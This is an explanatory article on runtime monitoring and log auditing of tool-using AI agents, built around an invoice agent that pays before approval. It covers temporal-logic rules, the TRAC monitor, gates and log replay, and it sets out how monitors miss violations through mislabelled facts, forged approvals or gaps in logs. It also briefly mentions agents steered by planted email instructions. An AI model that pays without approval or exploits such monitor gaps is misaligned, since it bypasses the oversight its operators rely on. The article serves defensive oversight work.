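# Runtime Monitoring and Log Auditing of AI Systems

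## What monitors and log auditors do

Runtime monitoring and log auditing both check the behaviour of an AI system against a rule. A runtime monitor is a program that checks the system while it runs and, depending on how engineers have connected it, can warn somebody or stop an action. A log auditor is a program or person that examines the recorded history afterwards. Most of the theory behind both comes from ordinary software. Much of the interest in applying it to AI comes from the use of *agents*, which are language models that can use tools to send mail, change files or move money. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) points out that assessing an agent takes more than reading its text, because a tool call can change an outside system and one change can affect later decisions.

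### An invoice in six steps

Suppose a company has an agent that handles incoming invoices. It can read mail, look up suppliers in a register, write to staff and order payments from the bank. The company has one firm rule for it: no payment before the finance manager's approval. A supplier sends an invoice for $12,400, and this happens:

| Step | Input to the agent | Output of the agent | Facts |
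|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mail from the supplier, invoice attached | Call that opens the attachment | invoice |
| 2 | Text of the invoice | Call that looks up the supplier | none |
| 3 | Matching entry in the register | Message asking the manager for approval | none |
| 4 | Automatic reply: "In a meeting, will look at approvals at noon" | Call that orders the payment | paid |
| 5 | Receipt from the bank | Entry in the ledger | none |
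| 6 | The manager's answer: "Fine, go ahead" | Message telling the supplier that the money is on its way | approved |

The agent has broken the rule because it sent the payment at step 4, even though the manager approved it at step 6.

An agent's *history* is the sequence of its inputs and outputs, which much of the literature calls a *trace*. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) writes it as (i₁, o₁, i₂, o₂, …), with one input and one output per step. The paper treats whatever produces the outputs as a black box, meaning the checker has no access to the source code or the model's weights. For tool-using agents, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of a trace as user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, which leaves out the model's internal reasoning.

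A *prefix* is the part of a history from its start up to some step, so steps 1 to 4 are a prefix but steps 4 to 6 are not. When the agent orders the payment, only the four-step prefix exists, and a live checker can use nothing else.

A *property* is a rule written as a function that takes a history and returns a value, called the *verdict*. The property "no payment before approval" returns *undecided* on steps 1 to 3 and *violated* on steps 1 to 4. It still returns *violated* on all six steps, because a late approval does not change the order of events. If the manager's approval had arrived at step 4, before the payment call, the verdict would have been *satisfied*. Alamdari and colleagues also allow numerical verdicts, such as how often an event occurs.

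The labels in the last column of the table come from a *labelling function*, which translates the raw history of mail and tool calls into the payments and approvals that the rule is about. Labelling a step as "paid" is easy because the name of the tool call is enough. "Approved" is harder. The automatic reply at step 4 contains the word "approvals", so a crude labeller that searches for "approv" would mark that step as approved, and the checker would miss the violation even though its logic is sound. The labeller would also miss the real approval at step 6. According to Alamdari and colleagues, a labeller can be a classifier, a unit test, a person or another language model, and it may need the whole history because a single message often contains only part of the relevant information. Their proof that the checker's final verdicts are correct relies on the strong assumption that the labelling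 function is perfect. Ferrando warns that an agent's own statement that an action has approval does not count as approval.

### During the run or afterwards

In *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. This definition covers both *online monitoring*, where the monitor receives steps as they happen, and *offline monitoring*, where it reads a recording. The same program can often do both. For example, Alamdari and colleagues build their log auditor by running a monitor on every prefix of a log.

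An online monitor reaches its verdict on the invoice at step 4, so it has to work incrementally, on a partial history, and without slowing the agent too much. An offline monitor that reads the log the next morning has none of these constraints. It can start at the payment and search backwards for an approval, or go back and forth through the log as often as needed, but it runs too late to stop the payment. Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques*, therefore consider offline monitoring better suited to double-checking systems in which people already have fairly high confidence. It is not obvious that language-model agents deserve that confidence, because an instruction planted in an email can steer one into a harmful series of tool calls, as Kekatos and colleagues describe.

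Runtime verification got its name from a workshop, first held in Paris on 23 July 2001 according to Tian (2022), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems*. Companies already had software for monitoring their computer networks, but generating the monitor automatically from a formal specification was new. *Monitoring Java Programs with Java PathExplorer* (Havelund and Roşu, 2001) describes an early tool that modifies a program's bytecode so that the running program sends events to an observer. The tool was meant for use both in testing and during the operation of safety-critical systems. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, cautions that the community does not agree on the difference between runtime verification and runtime monitoring.

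### Always, eventually, until, once

In the early years every tool had its own notation. Tian reports that researchers then mostly settled on temporal logic, usually some variant of *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which goes back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli. LTL formulas combine facts like those in the last column of the table using "not" (¬), "and", "or", "implies" (→) and operators for time.

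The symbol □ means *always*, so □ ¬overdrawn means that the company's account must not be overdrawn at any step from now on.

The symbol ◇ means *eventually*. The formula ◇ paid is true if a payment occurs at this step or any later one. The formula □ (invoice → ◇ paid) combines the two operators and means that whenever an invoice arrives, a payment occurs at that step or later. Alamdari and colleagues use this rule as an example because a payment the next minute and a payment months later both comply with it.

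*Until* (U) expresses the approval rule as ¬paid U approved. Under the standard "until", this formula is true if approval eventually comes and no payment occurs at any step before the first approval. If the manager rejects the invoice and the agent correctly never pays, the formula never becomes true. Bartocci and colleagues mention a weak version of the operator that doesn't require approval to come.

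*Once in the past* (◆) lets a formula refer to earlier steps instead of later ones. The formula □ (paid → ◆ approved) means that every payment must have an approval at the same step or an earlier one. A refused invoice does not violate the formula, and the monitor can judge each payment from the prefix alone. Kekatos and colleagues use a rule of the same shape for destructive actions such as deletions. One of their recorded logs holds four calls: a database search, a read, a confirmation for deletion, and the deletion. Their labelling step discards the search and the read, which leaves an approval followed by a destructive action, so the monitor raises no alarm. In another log, an export has no approval before it, and the monitor raises an alarm.

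Under both versions of the approval rule, once the manager has approved one invoice, the agent can pay every later invoice without asking, because "approved" remains true of the past. Tying each approval to a particular invoice x fixes this, as in □ ∀x (paid(x) → ◆ approved(x)). Plain LTL cannot express this formula, but Kekatos and colleagues use a richer logic that can.

### Satisfied, violated, undecided

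LTL assigns truth values to infinite sequences, but logs are finite. Leucker and Schallhart, working with Andreas Bauer, dealt with this by considering every possible continuation of the log. The verdict is satisfied if the formula is true on all continuations, violated if it is false on all of them, and otherwise what they call "inconclusive".

On the invoice agent's history, ¬paid U approved and ◇ paid are both undecided for three steps. From step 4 on, the first is violated and the second is satisfied. □ ¬overdrawn is undecided at all six steps, and it would stay undecided over a longer history without an overdraft, because the next payment might overdraw the account. While a system is running, a plain "always" rule like this one can be violated but never conclusively satisfied, and a plain "eventually" rule can be satisfied but never conclusively violated. □ (invoice → ◇ paid) has both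 limits, so it stays undecided for as long as the agent runs.

Leucker and Schallhart think it is misleading to call a rule true until something breaks it, because this hides the difference between a rule that can no longer fail and one that has not failed yet. They require a monitor to have *impartiality*, which means that it gives no final verdict while another outcome is possible, and *anticipation*, which means that it gives the final verdict as soon as no other outcome is possible.

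Some researchers find three verdicts too coarse. Decker (2010), in *A Continuous Truth Domain for Runtime Verification*, observes that a long run without a violation inspires more confidence than a short one, although both are formally undecided, and he works out verdicts on a continuous scale. Tian is sceptical of a more modest scheme that splits "undecided" into "probably true" and "probably false", because without further information about the system, a run with no violation so far gives no grounds for saying which outcome is more likely. That seems right for a formula alone. A measured error rate for an agent would provide such information, and Tian's own remedy is to build assumptions about the system into the monitor.

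In practice, an undecided verdict is often harmless. A monitor that stopped the agent whenever the approval rule was undecided would never let it past step 1. At step 4, it is more useful to check whether this payment would change the verdict to "violated".

### What happens after the verdict

Runtime verification in Leucker and Schallhart's strict sense ends with detection. Anything further depends on how the monitor is connected to the agent.

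The monitor may simply alert a person. At step 4, the finance manager gets a phone alert while in a meeting. An alert helps only if somebody reads it in time and can act on it, for example by recalling the payment.

A *synchronous gate* holds the payment call until the verdict arrives. Since the verdict at step 4 is "violated", the gate refuses the call and the bank never receives it. Ferrando also lists pausing, replacing the action, requesting approval and escalating to someone else as options while the call is on hold, though not every connection supports all of these. A refused call stays in the history as an attempt, so anyone who audits the log later has to distinguish payment orders from completed payments, or the record will seem to show money leaving when none did.

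An *asynchronous monitor* receives a copy of each event and reviews it while the agent keeps working. The agent runs faster because it never waits for a verdict. However, the verdict on step 4 may arrive after the payment has gone through, when the agent is already writing to the supplier. Someone can still try to recover the money.

Cassar and colleagues describe a range of compromises between these two, using the rule that a user cannot make a transaction before logging in. At one extreme, the entire system stops at every event until the monitor has finished processing it, and at the other, the system never stops. One arrangement in between makes the system wait only at events that could break the rule, which in this example are the transactions. For the invoice agent, these events are the payment calls, so step 4 waits and the other five steps run without waiting.

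A monitor described as "synchronous" can still act too late to prevent an operation. In the survey's example, the monitor detects the problem promptly and halts the offending component right after the transaction event, but the transaction has already taken place. Ferrando uses a stricter criterion, under which prevention requires a connection that can hold an operation before its release. Merely observing an event labelled "before" does not meet it.

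### Audits of procedures and tests before release

"Audit" more commonly refers to an examination of an organisation. Such an audit of this company would ask whether the finance department has an approval policy, who may sign, and who is responsible for the agent's mistakes. The company could pass it on the same day as the premature payment. Alamdari and colleagues, drawing on surveys of the field, describe AI audits in general as inconsistent across organisations, with no widely adopted standards and limited access to models and data. They use "auditing" more narrowly, to mean a systematic and possibly independent examination of a system's past behaviour against a prescribed set of properties.

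Tests before release also examine behaviour, but the testers choose the inputs. They make up invoices, run the agent on them and compare the results with what they expected. A monitor or log auditor works with whatever inputs arise in actual use, which is why Leucker and Schallhart call runtime verification a form of passive testing. Those inputs can include cases a test team might not have thought of, such as an automatic reply arriving between the request for approval and the answer. The methods overlap, since a test run also leaves a log and a log auditor can apply the same rules to it. Alamdari and colleagues evaluated their auditor this way, on the action logs of language-model agents in simulated delivery, cooking and science tasks.

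## Turning a monitor into a log auditor by replaying prefixes

Alamdari and colleagues define the monitor and the log auditor through the same function. Write I for the set of possible inputs and O for the set of possible outputs, so that one step of a history is a pair p = (i, o). A property is then a function

f : (I × O)⁺ → V

where (I × O)⁺ means all sequences of at least one step and V is the set of verdicts. A *monitor* for f is a program that computes f. A *log auditor* for f is a program that computes a longer answer, f′, with one verdict for every prefix:

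f′(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = ( f(p₁), f(p₁, p₂), …, f(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) )

Given a history of five steps, a monitor returns one verdict and a log auditor returns five. The first verdict depends only on step 1, the second on steps 1 and 2, and so on up to the full history. Any monitor can be turned into a log auditor by calling it on each prefix in turn and keeping the verdicts.

The proof is only one line long, but it means that a company with a working monitor for its invoice agent can also use it to check last year's logs, without writing a second program. The construction doesn't depend on how the monitor works inside, so it applies to a logic checker, a trained classifier or a language model that reads a transcript and gives an opinion. The list of verdicts also shows where the problem occurred. If the verdict changes from "undecided" to "violated" at step 143 of a 200-step log, an auditor can go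 straight to the offending payment. With a single "violated" for the whole log, someone would have to search for it.

The formal definitions set no limit on computation time. A program that takes a week to compute f still counts as a monitor for f, although it would be too slow to be useful for holding a payment.

### Rewriting the rule at each step

The paper's own monitor, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), works by *progression*, rewriting the rule after each step into what the rest of the history must still satisfy. Bacchus and Kabanza (2000) had earlier used this technique in an automated planner that tries out sequences of actions, for instance to rearrange stacks of blocks. They gave the planner rules such as never dismantling a stack that is already correct. It rewrote its rules after every action it tried and abandoned a sequence once a rule became "false".

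In the table, φ and χ are any formulas, prg(φ) is what φ becomes after the current step, and ○ is LTL's operator for "at the next step".

| Formula | After the current step |
|---|---|
| a single fact, such as pay | true if the fact holds at this step, otherwise false |
| ¬φ | ¬prg(φ) |
| φ ∧ χ ("and") | prg(φ) ∧ prg(χ) |
| φ ∨ χ ("or") | prg(φ) ∨ prg(χ) |
| ○φ | φ |
| □φ | prg(φ) ∧ □φ |
| ◇φ | prg(φ) ∨ ◇φ |
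| φ U χ | prg(χ) ∨ (prg(φ) ∧ (φ U χ)) |

Take a log of five steps with one fact each: receive, read, pay, approve, report. The agent receives an invoice, reads it, pays it, gets the approval too late and reports back to the supplier. The rule is ¬pay U approve, "no payment until approval". TRAC begins with the rule as written and with no evidence, and then repeats the same loop at every step:

1. It takes the step's input and output. In live use the output comes fresh from the model, and in an audit it comes from the log.
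2. The labelling function turns the history so far into a set of facts.
3. Progression rewrites the current formula using those facts.
4. If the formula has changed, TRAC adds an entry to the *witness*, which is the evidence for its verdict. The entry holds the step number, the input, the output, the facts and the new formula.
5. TRAC reports "violated" if the formula is now false, "satisfied" if it is true and "undecided" otherwise, together with the witness.

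At step 1 the only fact is receive. There is no approval and no payment, so by the last row of the table the rule becomes false ∨ (true ∧ (¬pay U approve)). That simplifies to ¬pay U approve, the formula TRAC started with, so the verdict is "undecided". Step 2 gives the same result. At step 3 there is a payment, so the formula becomes false ∨ (false ∧ (¬pay U approve)), which is false, and the verdict is "violated". Since "false" stays false under progression, the approval at step 4 changes nothing, and TRAC returns undecided, undecided, violated, violated, violated. The witness has a single entry, for step 3, because the formula changed only there.

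Rewriting can also track obligations, such as those created by the rule □ (receive → ◇ pay). At step 1 of the same log, this rule becomes ◇ pay ∧ □ (receive → ◇ pay), which means the company owes a payment and the general rule still applies. The payment at step 3 removes the first part and leaves the original rule. The witness now contains the invoice and the payment but skips the reading in between. If the log had stopped at step 2, the verdict would have been "undecided", but the leftover formula would have included the outstanding payment.

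Runtime verification tools more often compile a rule into an automaton, a set of states and the transitions between them. The automaton for ¬pay U approve has three states: waiting, satisfied and violated. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression because engineers can add or remove a rule without recompiling anything and people can read the leftover formula. In another version of TRAC, they insert that formula into the agent's prompt to try to prevent violations. However, the formula can grow with the number of events, as Bauer and Falcone note in *Decentralised LTL monitoring* (2011). If three invoices arrive before any payment, the rule □ (receive → ◇ pay) becomes ◇ pay ∧ ◇ pay ∧ ◇ pay ∧ □ (receive → ◇ pay). Merging the duplicates fixes this case, and Bauer and Falcone say that simplification rules usually prevent the problem in practice.

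### What the verdicts guarantee

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is *sound*, meaning that if it returns "violated", no continuation of the history can satisfy the rule, and if it returns "satisfied", no continuation can violate it. The proof uses Bacchus and Kabanza's theorem that an infinite sequence satisfies a formula from step i onwards exactly when it satisfies the rewritten formula from step i + 1 onwards. Applying the theorem once per step shows that the full sequence satisfies the original rule exactly when the part still to come satisfies the current formula. TRAC returns "violated" when that formula becomes "false", which no continuation satisfies, and "satisfied" when it becomes "true", which every continuation satisfies.

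The theorem assumes a perfect labelling function, one that never assigns a wrong fact or leaves out a relevant one. When Alamdari and colleagues used language models as labellers, accuracy ranged from 77% to 99%, depending on the model and task. Even at 98%, with one fact to decide per step, a 200-step log would contain about four wrong labels, and a single wrong label can make the verdict wrong. A false "approve" at step 2 of the example would make TRAC return "satisfied" for the rest of the log, including the payment.

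Progression is also *incomplete*, meaning it sometimes returns "undecided" when a final verdict would be correct. Bacchus and Kabanza give two reasons for this.

One is that progression does not account for what can still happen in the world. Their example is a plan that uses up a resource it will need later. Similarly, if the company closes its only bank account, ◇ pay can no longer come true, but progression leaves the formula unchanged. For a log auditor this is arguably not an error. The log could still conceivably continue with a payment from the closed account, so f itself is undecided here.

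The other is that progression does not check a formula for contradictions. Suppose one company rule says it must eventually pay and another says it must never pay, and TRAC monitors them together as ◇ pay ∧ □ ¬pay. No history can satisfy both, so the correct verdict is "violated" from step 1. But a step without a payment leaves the formula unchanged, so TRAC returns "undecided" until a payment occurs, which may never happen. Detecting all such contradictions is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for it. A progression step, by contrast, takes time proportional to the length of the formula.

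Bauer and Falcone claim in a 2011 theorem that "undecided" is the correct verdict if the rewritten formula is neither true nor false. The contradictory pair of rules is a counterexample, unless the monitor also recognises every formula logically equivalent to "false". Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge the gap and quote the later journal version of the 2011 paper, which describes such cases as "more of theoretical than practical merit". That is probably fair. The gap matters more for an auditor, which misses a violation, than for a planner, which only loses search time when it misses a dead end. But in this example the fault lies with whoever wrote the rules, and checking the rules before deployment would find it.

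### Restarting the rule after a verdict

TRAC adds no new information after its first final verdict. Whether or not the agent pays three more invoices without approval the next day, the list continues with "violated". A wrong label can also make the verdict permanent. Alamdari and colleagues therefore add a version that restores the original rule and empties the witness after every "violated" or "satisfied", so that an auditor can see how often an agent breaks a rule. In their tests on logs, this version found violations more reliably than language models judging the logs unaided.

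| Step | Fact | Base version | Reset version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | receive | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | read | undecided | undecided |
| 3 | pay | violated | violated |
| 4 | approve | violated | satisfied |
| 5 | report | violated | undecided |

The base version shows whether the run as a whole has broken the rule by a given step. An auditor who counts its "violated" entries gets three, although the agent broke the rule once. The reset version gets the count right, but its later verdicts are easy to misread. "Satisfied" at step 4 refers only to a copy of the rule that started at that step, so the payment still broke the rule. "Undecided" at step 5 refers to another copy. An auditor who reads only the last line would miss the violation. The soundness theorem covers only the base version.

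Resetting can also turn a compliant run into a violation. Suppose an agent correctly receives, approves and then pays. The base version returns undecided, satisfied, satisfied. The reset version, if it follows the published algorithm, returns undecided, satisfied, violated, because it restores the rule after the approval and the payment then has no approval since the restart. Under this formula, the reset version would raise a false alarm on every first payment that comes a step after its approval.

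Rules of the form "always …" avoid this problem because they never reach "satisfied" while the agent is running, but a reset can drop a pending obligation. One rule in the paper's simulated science tasks requires an agent that opens a door to go through it at the next step. An agent that opens one door, opens another and then looks around has broken the rule twice. The reset version reports the first violation when the agent opens the second door. It then restores the original rule, which drops the obligation to go through the second door, so it reports one violation instead of two.

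Ferrando warns against resetting after every rejection for a similar reason, because a reset can erase an approval, or the revocation of one, that later decisions depend on. He proposes a gate that keeps the relevant history and checks only whether the current request is permissible. For payments, the gate evaluates pay → ◆ approve at each step. This check flags step 3 of the five-step log and accepts the run receive, approve, pay. It would also accept another payment after the late approval. Ferrando adds that a separate audit monitor can still keep a record of the earlier violation. Similarly, an auditor can run this check alongside the base version of TRAC to get both a list of the unapproved payments and a verdict on the whole run.

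### The cost of rereading

Calling a monitor on every prefix can be wasteful. Alamdari and colleagues do not calculate the cost, but it follows from counting steps. If the monitor starts afresh each time, it reads one step, then two, then three, and so on up to n:

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 step-reads

A monitor that keeps its state between steps reads each step once, so a log of n steps takes n step-reads. For a 200-step log, that is 200 step-reads, compared with 20,100 for replaying every prefix. If each step contains 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the totals are 100,000 and 10.05 million tokens. Replaying takes (n + 1)/2 times as many step-reads, a ratio that roughly doubles when the log doubles in length.

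An appendix to the TRAC paper defines a monitor that keeps its state. It consists of a set of states, a starting state and a function that takes the current state and the new step and returns the next state and a verdict. In TRAC, the current formula can serve as the state. Because the definition allows infinitely many states, it also covers a monitor that keeps the entire history as its state and rereads it at every step, even though this would save nothing.

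When the labeller is a language model, the token total depends largely on how much of the history it reads. Formally, the labelling function takes the whole history at every step, and a labeller that rereads all of it uses 10.05 million tokens no matter how fast the logic is. In their audit tests, Alamdari and colleagues gave the labeller one action at a time, which keeps the total close to 100,000 tokens plus the repeated instructions. However, a labeller that sees only one action may not recognise "Fine, go ahead" as the answer to a request three steps earlier.

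A language model that judges the transcript directly keeps no state between calls, so it must read each prefix from the beginning. Calling it only at steps that could break the rule uses fewer tokens. With five payments, at steps 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200, the model reads 600 steps in total, or 300,000 tokens. The auditor gets five verdicts instead of 200, but the other 195 would not reveal any further violations because only a payment can break this rule.

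### From log auditor back to monitor

A log auditor for f′ can also be turned into a monitor for f, so the two are equivalent in what they can decide. The paper doesn't discuss this, but it follows from the definition of f′. The last entry of f′(p₁, …, pₙ) is f(p₁, …, pₙ), which is what a monitor for f has to return. Running the log auditor on the log so far after every step of the agent, and keeping only the last verdict each time, therefore gives a monitor.

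Auditors that run again after every step can differ greatly in how much they read. For a log of n steps, an auditor that goes through the log in a single pass needs n(n + 1)/2 step-reads. One that itself starts a monitor afresh on every prefix needs n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, which for 200 steps is 1,353,400 step-reads, or about 677 million tokens. Speed also matters, because an auditor that takes ten minutes would delay every payment by ten minutes.

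The equivalence applies only to auditors that fit the definition. The third entry of f′ depends only on the first three steps, so an examiner who reads a whole log and then marks step 3 as a violation because of something at step 150 is not computing f′.

A replayed monitor, like a live one, cannot use hindsight. Suppose a message saying "Approved" arrives from the finance manager's address at step 2, the agent pays at step 3, and at step 4 the manager writes that someone had broken into her account and that she approved nothing. The replay returns "satisfied" at steps 2 and 3 because its k-th verdict uses only the first k steps. The base version of TRAC never revises that verdict, even though a person with the complete log can see that the payment had no valid approval.

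This restriction helps engineers find out whether a monitor would have caught a problem in time, but they can easily break it by accident. If they give the labeller the complete log when it labels step 2, it may detect the forged approval, and the replay will then contain a warning that no live monitor could have given.

### Conditions for a faithful replay

A replay is faithful if it gives the same verdicts the monitor gave, or would have given, during the run. Ferrando's AgenticRV can record events and replay them for a fresh analysis. Whether the verdicts match depends on the log and the monitor's setup.

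The log has to contain everything the live monitor received, in the order it was received. Ferrando uses this order of delivery, which may differ from the order of the timestamps. Even steps that look irrelevant can matter. In one of his experiments, an agent may repair a system only if, among other things, the last approval is at most six steps old. If someone deletes two diagnostic steps from the archive to save space, an approval that was seven steps old appears to be five steps old, and the replay accepts a repair that the live monitor rejected.

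Missing fields cause similar problems. In another experiment, Ferrando had an agent make eight requests to send incident reports, two of which were legitimate. With full information, the monitors allowed those two and blocked the other six. When he removed the identifier that tied each event to an incident, one unsafe request got through because an approval for incident A looked like an approval for incident B. When the monitor that checked approvals received events from only one of the two channels, it blocked both legitimate requests because their approvals were on the other channel. These were live runs, but replaying a log with the same gaps would cause the same problems.

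A log can also contain events that the live monitor never received. If events fail to reach a monitor, AgenticRV marks that monitor as out of sync so that it does not continue from an outdated state. A later replay from a full archive would then return verdicts that nobody had at the time. The replay is better for judging the agent, but it misrepresents how the live monitor performed.

The monitor also has to start from a fresh state. A "satisfied" verdict left over from the previous log would clear every payment in the next one. The log also has to begin where the monitored run began. If an archive splits a run into daily files, with the approval in Monday's file and the payment in Tuesday's, a fresh monitor replaying only Tuesday's file will report a violation that never happened.

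Finally, the replay needs the same version of the labeller, including its prompt and examples, and the labeller has to give repeatable answers, which a language model may not do. Alamdari and colleagues ran their labelling models at a temperature of 0.2. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of words, and above zero the same message can get different labels on different runs. Progression involves no chance, so engineers can make the verdicts repeatable by storing the labels in the log. A replay from stored labels will also repeat any labelling mistakes.

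### Running a new monitor over old logs

Engineers often replay a log to test a deliberate change, such as a new labeller. The crude labeller that searched the six-step invoice log for "approv" mistook the manager's automatic reply for an approval, so the base version returns "undecided" three times and then "satisfied" three times. If engineers replace it with a labeller that recognises automatic replies, the same rule on the same log gives "undecided" three times and then "violated" three times. The company has now found a premature payment that its live monitor missed, and it can search the rest of the archive for others. AgenticRV carries out no interventions during a replay, so replaying an old violation doesn't block anything in the live system.

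Engineers can also replay logs of harmless runs to estimate a new monitor's *benign firing rate*, the share of harmless runs on which it raises an alarm, before connecting it to a live agent. The reset version's false alarm on the sequence receive, approve, pay would show up on the first correctly approved invoice.

Changing one component at a time helps, because if the rule and the labeller both change, either could have caused a new verdict. Testing a new rule takes little compute when the log already contains labels for all the facts the rule uses, because TRAC can then rewrite formulas without calling a language model. A rule about recent changes to a supplier's bank details would probably need new labels, so the labeller would have to process the old logs again.

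A replay can't show what would have happened if the new monitor had been running at the time. In the formal model of Alamdari and colleagues, each output of the agent depends on the whole history before it. If a monitor with the better labeller had blocked the payment at step 4, the agent would have received a refusal instead of the bank's receipt. It might have waited for the manager, asked again or looked for another way to pay. Steps 5 and 6 of the log were recorded after the payment went through, so they don't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

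## Rules that only a closed log or several logs can decide

The invoice company might add a second rule, that its agent must eventually pay every invoice. This rule, written □ (invoice → ◇ paid), is a *response* property, meaning that one kind of event must follow another. It stays undecided for as long as the agent runs.

After any history, the agent might make one last payment and receive no more invoices, which satisfies the rule, or receive a new invoice and never pay again, which violates it. A three-valued monitor would therefore never report a violation, even if the agent ignored an invoice for ten years, and neither would an auditor that replays the monitor on the log.

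A *safety* property is one where every violation shows up after finitely many steps, such as the rule that an account must never be overdrawn. A *liveness* property is one that any finite history can be extended to satisfy, such as the invoice rule. Decker cites a theorem by Alpern and Schneider that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. In the approval rule ¬paid U approved, the safety part forbids payments before the first approval, and a monitor can catch a violation live. The liveness part requires approval to come eventually, and no finite history can show that it never will.

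Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, call a prefix good if its verdict is "satisfied" and bad if its verdict is "violated". A rule is *monitorable* after a given prefix if some continuation still leads to a good or bad prefix. Otherwise the prefix is "ugly", and further monitoring is pointless. The overdraft rule is monitorable while nobody has overdrawn the account, because an overdraft could still happen. For the invoice rule, every prefix is ugly. Such rules are common. According to Mascle, Neider and colleagues, in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, 44% of the formulas that Bauer and colleagues used in their experiments are not monitorable.

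### Treating the log as complete

At the end of the year, the company closes the agent's log and gives it to an auditor. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) examine LTLf, a version of LTL for histories that end. Its formulas look the same, but ◇ paid requires a payment at the current step or a later step of the log, and □ covers only the steps up to the last one. If the log contains no payment at or after the last invoice, □ (invoice → ◇ paid) is false, and the auditor can report a violation.

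An auditor who has run TRAC can get this verdict from the leftover formula. Since nothing more will happen, every remaining ◇ or U part becomes "false" and every remaining □ part becomes "true". If a payment is outstanding, the leftover formula ◇ paid ∧ □ (invoice → ◇ paid) becomes false ∧ true, which is false. For rules containing ○, someone must also decide what "at the next step" means at the last step.

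A log that ends too early can cause false alarms. Suppose ten invoices arrive every day and the agent pays each one exactly twelve days later. A 30-day log then contains 300 invoices, and the 120 from the last twelve days are still unpaid. An auditor who checks each invoice separately, using □ ∀x (invoice(x) → ◇ paid(x)), will report 120 violations even though the agent has done nothing wrong. The plain formula, which doesn't track individual invoices, would only hide the problem, because a single payment at the end of the log satisfies it for every earlier invoice.

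Finite-trace semantics works best for tasks with a natural end. As *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* notes, LTLf underlies the constraints on plans in PDDL 3.0, a language for describing planning problems. The delivery rules in the TRAC experiments come from PDDL, and a delivery task ends when the last package arrives. An invoice agent may run for years, so the auditor has to choose a cut-off. Skipping invoices less than 30 days old would remove the 120 false alarms but would add a deadline that the original rule doesn't have.

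### Four verdicts

Bauer and colleagues combine the two approaches in a logic called RV-LTL. If the three-valued verdict is final, RV-LTL keeps it. If it is "undecided", RV-LTL evaluates the prefix as if the log ended there and adds "presumably" to the result. For the invoice rule, this gives:

| Step | Event | Three-valued | Four-valued | If the log ended here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice A arrives | undecided | presumably violated | violated |
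| 2 | Agent reads it | undecided | presumably violated | violated |
| 3 | Agent pays A | undecided | presumably satisfied | satisfied |
| 4 | Invoice B arrives | undecided | presumably violated | violated |

A payment before approval, by contrast, gets a plain "violated", so the person reading the verdicts can tell an outstanding obligation from a permanent breach. Engineers can build the monitor by running a three-valued monitor and a finite-trace monitor side by side and combining their verdicts.

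Bauer and colleagues add the fourth verdict partly so that a rule and its negation get opposite verdicts. With three verdicts, "the agent pays every invoice" and "the agent leaves some invoice unpaid" both stay undecided forever. The four-valued version separates them, but it also gives different verdicts to some formulas that mean the same in ordinary LTL, such as ¬○paid and ○¬paid. At the last step of a prefix, ¬○paid is presumably satisfied because no next step with a payment exists yet, while ○¬paid is presumably violated because it requires a next step to exist.

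"Presumably" is arguably too strong. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) objects that, in its example of a light, the presumptive verdict depends only on the light's last observed state. The invoice rule has a similar problem. An agent that has promptly paid 500 invoices gets "presumably violated" when the next one arrives, while an agent that has ignored 500 invoices can get "presumably satisfied" from the plain formula by paying one. An alarm connected to "presumably violated" would go off on every harmless run in which an invoice waits at least one step for payment. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) describes the two middle verdicts as "currently true" and "currently false", which seems more accurate. Read that way, they are useful as a list of what the agent still has to do.

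Mascle and colleagues refine the verdict differently, by grading how badly a history breaks an "always" rule. Their monitor tracks whether the condition holds at every step, at all but finitely many steps, at infinitely many steps, or at least once. If a drone must always fly stably but wobbles during take-off, the monitor reports that the strictest version has failed while the weaker ones remain open. All the formulas from the earlier experiments are monitorable in this sense, but this helps little with the invoice rule. The first step without an invoice trivially meets the condition "any invoice here gets paid", which satisfies the weakest version, and the other three are never decided.

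### Adding a deadline

A response rule becomes a safety property once it has a deadline. Alamdari and colleagues used such a rule in TextWorld, a text-based game in which their agents prepared meals. An agent may take the knife only if it chops, slices or dices something within the next four steps. Writing "cut" for any of the three actions, the formula is

□ (take → ○(cut ∨ ○(cut ∨ ○(cut ∨ ○cut))))

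Here is an invented run in which the agent takes the knife and never uses it:

| Step | Action | Still required | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take knife | cut within four steps | undecided |
| 2 | examine knife | cut within three steps | undecided |
| 3 | open fridge | cut within two steps | undecided |
| 4 | take carrot | cut at the next step | undecided |
| 5 | examine carrot | none, the deadline has passed | violated |

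The agent has little time partly because another TextWorld rule requires it to examine every item immediately after taking it, which uses up two of the four steps. At step 5 the formula becomes false, so a live monitor and an auditor replaying the log both report the violation. If the log stopped at step 3, both would correctly return "undecided". Under LTLf, the shortened log would violate the rule even though the agent still had two steps left.

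For invoices, a deadline in days makes more sense than one in steps. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011) extends three-valued monitoring to a timed version of LTL. A simpler solution is to have the labelling function produce the fact "overdue" when an invoice is 30 days old and still unpaid, so that the rule becomes □ ¬overdue. The monitor then needs a regular clock signal, for instance once a day. Without one, if an agent crashes after receiving an invoice, it produces no further steps and the monitor can't detect that the deadline has passed.

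Adding a deadline also changes what counts as a violation. An agent that pays on day 31 breaks the new rule but complies with the old one. Logic can't determine whether 30 days is the right limit, so somebody has to decide. The monitor can report a missed deadline immediately, but a gate has no action to block because a missed deadline is an omission.

### Reading the log from the end

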